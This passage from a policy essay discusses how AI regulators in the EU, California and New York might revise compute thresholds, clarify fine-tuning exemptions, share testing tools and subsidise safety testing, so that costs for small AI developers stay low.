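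However, someone has to revise the thresholds. A Commission spokesperson told Pinsent Masons' news service, Out-Law, that the EU should adjust its threshold over time and add tests of capability, but the EU does not appear to have changed the threshold yet. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), which predates the final amendments, explains that California's officials can only send recommendations to the legislature, whereas New York's law lets regulators make rules themselves. Legislatures could let each recommended threshold take effect automatically unless they vote against it.

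Changing the compute threshold may not be enough if training compute becomes a poor measure of danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended that policymakers also be able to replace the measure. Maldonado wants Congress to have CAISI develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. A national definition would also help reduce differences between states. CSIS finds that frontier frameworks largely agree on practices but differ on which developers and models they cover. Without a national definition, a small firm would pay some fixed costs again in each state.

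Clear exemptions, such as New York's for companies that only use other developers' models, save small companies legal fees. The rules on fine-tuning are less clear. *More on SB 53* states that companies that fine-tune someone else's model have no duties under California's law, but a reader replied with a passage from the bill that seems to contradict this. A start-up might have to pay a lawyer to settle the question.

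A numerical limit would make such an exemption clearer. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* proposes covering a modified frontier model only if the fine-tuning used more than 15% of the original training compute. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that would mean spending over $15 million, which few small organisations could afford. In a lower tier, the same percentage would protect small organisations less, because 15% of Model A's training cost is only $180,000. The medical company, which spent about $80, would still be far below the limit.

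Shared testing tools reduce fixed costs. The EU's Code encourages companies to share test methods and equipment, and Ravindran and colleagues want India to build shared public AI infrastructure so that organisations don't each build their own. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* argues that software will have to do much of the checking, because human experts can't keep up with so many changing systems. Software can rerun a refusal test after every update, but it is less suited to spotting dangers that nobody has written a test for.

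Public subsidies could pay for the remaining work. California's frontier law provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing, but the state will build it only if the legislature funds it. Free computing would help universities, but it would save Model A's developer very little, because its automated tests need little computing and most of the expense is specialists' time. If a state spent $20,000 per model on ten days of testing by two specialists, testing 200 small developers' models would cost $4 million a year. The state could start with specialist biology models and models distilled from frontier models, which are the most likely to have dangerous abilities.
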